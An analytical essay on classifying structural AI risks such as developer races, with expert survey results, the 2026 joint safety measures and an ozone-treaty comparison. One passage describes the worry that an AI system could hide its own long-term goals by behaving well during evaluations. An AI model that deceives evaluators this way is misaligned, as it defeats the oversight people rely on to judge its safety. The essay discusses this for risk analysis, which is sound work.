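Much of the disagreement about whether structural risk should be a separate class, beside accidents and misuse, comes from people wanting lists for different purposes. Some want to list the direct causes of harm, and others want to list what could be changed to prevent it. A list of the causes of death in a town would include heart attacks but not smoking, even though smoking brought on many of the heart attacks. A list of what the town could change would include smoking instead. Similarly, if gradual disempowerment matters mainly because it makes an AI takeover more likely, it may not belong on the same list as a takeover.

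### Counting the same harm twice

One argument for a separate class is that a race between developers makes several other risks worse. Developers in a hurry test less, which makes accidents more likely, and release powerful models before the safeguards are ready, which makes misuse more likely. Changing a condition that raises both risks may do more good than working on either one, and people who list only accidents and misuse will miss that.

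Suppose a race raises the chance of a catastrophic accident from 4% to 10% and the chance of catastrophic misuse from 2% to 5%. Ending the race would lower the total risk by about 9 percentage points, while a technical breakthrough that halved the risk of accidents would lower it by 5. Someone who listed only accidents at 10% and misuse at 5% would probably fund the breakthrough.

But adding a third line, "race 9%", would make the total look like 24% when it is still about 15%. In this example, the race is a risk factor and causes no catastrophe of its own, so listing it beside accidents and misuse counts the same harm twice.

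*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) avoids this by keeping two lists. The core risks on the first list are loss of control, misuse, war between great powers, and the lasting entrenchment of something like a global dictatorship. The second list contains factors that worsen these risks, including racing, which leaves developers less able to be cautious, do safety research or notice signs of danger. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default.

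They then rate each core risk under different political arrangements. If the US government ran a single national project to build advanced AI first, they think the risk of misuse would be low, because few people could access the models, but the risk of war would be high. If governments mostly left companies alone, they rate the risk of misuse as high and the risk of war as medium. These ratings are only Barnett and Scher's judgement, but a single entry labelled "race" could not have shown how the risks differ between arrangements.

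The objection about double counting applies well to races between developers but less well to harms that build up from ordinary use. When pricing software raises petrol prices, or AI-written applications make it harder for employers to choose among job seekers, no accident or misuse has become more likely. A list of accidents and misuse would omit these harms, so adding them would not be double counting.

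### What alignment would leave behind

Another argument for a separate class is that those harms occur when AI systems already do what people intend, so even a complete solution to alignment would not prevent them. A field that worked only on alignment and misuse would never address them.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Justin compares structural harms from AI to those of oil, which brought rising seas, aggressive oil-rich states, microplastics and dirty city air without any one person being to blame. He also recalls *The Coal Question* (1865), in which the economist William Stanley Jevons worried that Britain would run out of coal. Because Jevons expected the country to fail at this first problem, he did not explore what would happen if people kept burning more fuel. Justin fears that misalignment and misuse, the AI dangers that come to mind first, similarly distract people from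 later ones.

This is a sensible warning against overconfidence, but it would support concern about any danger nobody has thought of yet, including a new kind of accident. Justin himself is wary of drawing strong conclusions from old predictions that failed.

Critics can make the same complaint about many claims of structural risk. If a developer shortens its safety tests, someone can say that competition made it careless, and if it pauses, they can say that it would have paused for longer without competition. Both explanations may be true, but someone who accepts them in advance can't learn from the developer's behavior whether competition affected it.

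The claims are easier to test when people state their predictions beforehand. If software raises petrol prices by weakening competition, margins should not rise at stations that had no local competitors. The German researchers checked this and could have found otherwise. Similarly, if competition shortens safety tests, a developer should test for less time after a close rival releases a better model than after a distant one does. Outsiders could check this if developers published when they began and finished testing each model.

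Misalignment is sometimes as hard to test for. Shah and colleagues worry most about a system that has its own long-term goals and behaves well during evaluations in order to hide them. If a system could do this, its good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that it is safe. Researchers have responded by looking for better tests, such as examining the model's internals, and few would conclude that misalignment should not be a class of risk. Likewise, if some structural claims are hard to refute, that is a reason to demand more precise ones.

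### Whether the remedies differ

Shah and colleagues group risks by the kind of remedy they need. That principle supports a separate class for structural risks, because better engineering and restricted access do little when the systems work and the users mean well. Structural risks need a third kind of remedy, usually a rule or agreement that changes many people's incentives.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, follow a similar plan. They describe four sources of catastrophe and propose remedies for each:

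| Source | Kind of cause | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, legal liability for developers |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
| Organisational risks | Accidental | Audits, several layers of defence, strong information security |
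| Rogue AIs | Internal to the AI system | Technical research on controlling AI |

Some remedies listed under one class of risk also address another. Legal liability appears under malicious use, but it is also a standard way to make a company pay for the harm it does to outsiders, which would ease a race between companies. Audits appear under organisational risks, but if competition discourages companies from paying for them, a regulator will have to require every company to have them.

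The remedies for structural risks also have little in common with each other. A competition authority can investigate petrol prices, but it can't reassure a government that fears for its submarines. Shah and colleagues left structural risks out of their plan because they see them as a much bigger category in which each risk often needs a "bespoke approach", and they doubt that any single technical solution would deal with most of them. On this account, the risks belong together because an AI developer can't do much about them. That is a good reason for a developer to set them aside, but it gives a government little idea of what to do.

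A more direct objection is that a few leading developers may be able to change the outcome. Perhaps half a dozen companies train the most capable models, and their leaders know each other, so they may be able to reach an agreement, whereas thousands of job seekers can't agree to write fewer letters. One expert who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* thought there were "very easy things" the industry could do to make a race less intense. For example, developers could set up a mutual, an insurance company that its policyholders own. Each developer would have to help pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a reason to inspect their safety measures and insist on minimum standards. The expert was less certain about what could work between countries.

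American nuclear power companies did something like this after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. They founded an institute that inspects and rates its members' plants, and their mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. But unlike AI developers, they also had a federal regulator that could close a plant, and they were local monopolies that seldom competed for the same customers.

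The objection is partly right about races between companies. In Gan's model, when one of three companies slowed down alone, it achieved about a quarter of what a common rule would have, and two companies could presumably do more. But this depends on there being few competitors, so it doesn't apply to the harms of ordinary use, which may involve millions of people.

### Risks without a culprit

People who classify risks by who meant harm or made a mistake leave out risks where nobody did either. No one is then responsible for reducing those risks, and researchers and funders overlook them. Justin thinks this has been happening since at least 2019.

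*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* offers a little evidence on whether people neglect structural risks. Its 272 participants reported which of 24 risks they knew about. Only 25% claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, compared with 46% for AI systems that pursue their own goals. But 57% claimed expertise in governance failure, which is at least as structural as competitive dynamics. This suggests that people neglect some structural risks and not others. The organisers recruited people who work on AI risk and governance, so the figures may not reflect the wider field.

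People can be responsible for reducing a risk even if no one is to blame for causing it. For nearly every risk, the experts also gave the most responsibility for acting to the developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it, such as legislators and regulators.

A separate class can remedy neglect of structural risks only if people can tell which risks belong in it, and its boundaries are unclear. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues discuss under malicious use a research team that hopes to save lives by publishing an AI system able to help with biology. Terrorists might use the system to make a weapon. Suppose ten teams have such a system and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A terrorist who used the system would be to blame for the attack, but much of the danger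 comes from how many teams can decide alone to publish, which is a feature of the situation rather than of any team.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* replaces classes with seven questions about each risk. They include whether anyone intends the harm, whether several agents interact, whether the harm falls on outsiders, and whether causes lead to effects linearly or through feedback loops and cascades. The paper associates the word "structural" with this last question. A race between developers would involve several agents, outsiders and feedback. The flood of job applications also involves many agents, but its causal path is fairly simple, since more letters make each one less informative. Someone who reserved "structural" for feedback and cascades might exclude the job applications, although they fit Zwetsloot and Dafoe's criterion very well.

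Vague boundaries are an objection to treating structural risk as a separate class, but not a decisive one, since accidents and misuse have them too, as the example of the reckless driver showed. The vagueness does matter for claims about how much risk is structural, such as the claim that most of the danger from AI is.

### Where existing lists put a race

Researchers who make lists of AI risks have had to decide these questions in practice, and they have decided them differently.

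Hendrycks and colleagues treat AI races as a separate class of risk, defined by competitive pressure to deploy unsafe AI "despite this being in no one's best interest". They include mass unemployment and dependence on AI in this class because they expect competition to drive both.

Shah and colleagues name structural risks as one of four areas of risk. Their examples are mostly slow changes in society, such as a gradual loss of control over politics and the economy. The examples do not include a race between developers, which Shah and colleagues mention elsewhere as a reason for the industry to agree on common standards.

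The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts risks into seven domains and 24 narrower headings, none of which is "structural". It puts competition under socioeconomic and environmental harm, which also covers the energy use of data centres. It puts loss of human agency under human–computer interaction, and the risks of interacting AI systems under technical safety. Someone looking for structural risks would have to search at least three domains.

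The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a heading for systemic risks, but a race between developers does not clearly fit under it. An interim version in 2024 treated competition between developers as a "cross-cutting risk factor", much as Barnett and Scher do.

| List | Race between developers | Slow loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Its own class | Mostly in the same class |
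| Shah and colleagues | A reason for common standards | Structural risk, outside the plan |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | One of 24 headings | Spread over several headings |
| *International AI Safety Report* | A risk factor in the 2024 version | Systemic risk |
| Barnett and Scher | A factor that worsens other risks | Partly loss of control, partly lock-in |

A separate class for structural risk is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to work on it. Shah and colleagues include the class but leave the work on it to others. Barnett and Scher have no such class, yet many of their roughly 400 research questions are about how companies and states could stop racing.

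A sensible compromise is to list harms and causes separately. The list of harms needs a separate entry for those that occur when nothing has failed, because they would otherwise be left out. Races belong on the list of causes, where their effect on accidents, misuse and war can be compared with that of bad engineering or weak security.

### How experts rate competition

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* included races in a list with other AI risks, so readers can see how they rank and what goes wrong when people try to rank them. It is a Delphi study, in which researchers question the same people several times and show them each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Because the answers are anonymous, participants can change their minds without deferring to a famous colleague. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place in September,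 October and November 2025.

Experts rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about, so 68 people rated competition. Each spread 100 points over five levels of harm that the risk might cause within five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). For example, giving 10 points to level 2, 40 to level 3, 35 to level 4 and 15 to level 5 would mean an average severity of 3.55 and a 15% chance of catastrophe. The experts did this once assuming that governments and organisations take no additional measures, and once assuming that they take "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

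| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Competition is tied for the highest average severity, but the ranking means little because the scores are so close. The 95% confidence interval for its chance of catastrophe runs from 12.0% to 21.6%, which includes the estimates for all the other risks in the table.

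Pragmatic measures cut the estimated chance of a catastrophe from competition by about 10 percentage points, one of the largest reductions in the study, but cut the estimate for concentrated power by only about 7 points. This counts against grouping structural risks together because they need similar remedies, since these experts apparently consider one much easier to reduce than the other. The change for misalignment, a drop of 8 points to 9%, was more like the change for competition. But the researchers didn't specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones, and risks with higher initial estimates had more room to fall.

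"Catastrophe" is also a broad term. It could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and human rights. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, this would count, even in a future that was good overall.

The experts' comments show the double counting. The survey defined competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of unsafe and error-prone systems, so anyone rating it had to think about the accidents it might cause. One expert revised their scores after reflecting that severe harms "can be traced back to bad competitive dynamics". Another counted the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot as a harm from competition, reasoning that competition leads companies to build chatbots that keep users talking. The same death could also count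 as a failure of the chatbot's safety. The researchers warn against combining the percentages for different risks into an overall chance of catastrophe, because they didn't ask the experts about the overall chance and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

When all the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, competition wasn't among the five most common choices. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by concentration of power with 24%. People who study competition may understand it better than their colleagues do, or they may have chosen to study it because it already worried them.

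The percentages are best read as opinions. The participants were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and earlier studies found that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than those who don't, and 79% of the participants came from Europe or North America.

An earlier survey, reported in 2021, shows that specialists were already unsure how to classify the dangers of AI. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 75 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenarios included a sudden takeover, misuse, war and the slow loss of control that Christiano had described. "Other scenarios" received the highest median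 probability, 20%. The researchers had little confidence in their answers, rating it at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The questions in the two surveys differ too much to show whether concern about structural risks has grown.

### The joint measures of September 2026

If races need remedies that apply to several competitors at once, the measures that companies and governments announced in September 2026 are a natural test.

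In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on how fast it develops AI, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to the Indian news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed with the essay and pledged that OpenAI would do the same, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

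On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, with the next exchange due by November. The White House accord on safety controls and audits followed four days later, and also calls for a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. He said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

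| Measure | Does it change incentives? | Can outsiders verify it? | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Slightly, by making it harder to race in secret | Yes, if the evaluators can publish what they find | No, each company can withdraw |
| Coordination on pace | It would, but nobody has agreed to a pace | Not yet | No |
| White House accord | Slightly, since breaking a public promise is embarrassing | Partly, through the auditors | No |
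| US–China dialogue | Hardly, though it may prevent a misunderstanding | There is little to verify yet | No |

None of these measures removes the advantage of being faster than a rival, so they do not properly test the claim that structural risks need joint remedies. As of early October 2026, nobody had tried the kind of joint remedy that the formal models recommend.

The order of events gives some support to the view that a few leading developers can change things alone. One company made a commitment, and a rival promised the same almost at once, without a treaty or a law. But the commitment was the easiest part of Amodei's proposal to accept. A developer that hosts an evaluator gives up some privacy and office space, while one that slows down could lose its lead. No company committed to the slower pace, which is what we would expect if the race is a collective action problem.

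The evaluators could still matter, since quick detection of cheating helps companies keep to a slower pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Companies that already have evaluators could check an agreement on pace from its first day. The dialogue with China could help in the same way, since governments that have never discussed an AI incident are unlikely to negotiate limits on AI. Neither government seems to be in a hurry to negotiate them, and Trump vowed on the day of the accord never to "stifle" AI.

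### Why the ozone treaty was easier

Countries have sometimes solved a problem of this kind. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, safe chemicals that worked well in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had meant any harm, and one person giving up hairspray made no noticeable difference.

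In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments turned the cuts into a ban. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, use of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99%, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040.

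Unlike the measures of 2026, the treaty was legally binding, changed its members' incentives, and had results that scientists could check. Members could not buy CFCs from countries that stayed outside, and poorer members got extra time and, later, money to switch to other chemicals. Scientists measuring the air reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions soon fell again.

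The problem was also easier in ways that skilled drafting cannot reproduce. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, even if no other country took part, the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, largely by preventing skin cancer deaths. The world's largest economy therefore had a reason to act alone, unlike the developers in the original payoff table. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and the biggest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. A country that made more CFCs than its neighbours gained no lasting power over them.

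With AI, being ahead is much of what competitors want, and there is no harmless substitute to sell instead. The closest thing to a CFC is probably the advanced computer chip. Barnett and Scher point out that training the most capable models takes many thousands of these chips, which makes a large project hard to hide. Governments could therefore count chips as they once counted tonnes of CFCs, and block their sale to countries outside an agreement. They also warn that this could change, for example if developers learn to train dangerous models with far fewer chips. A treaty that relied on counting chips would then be very hard to enforce.
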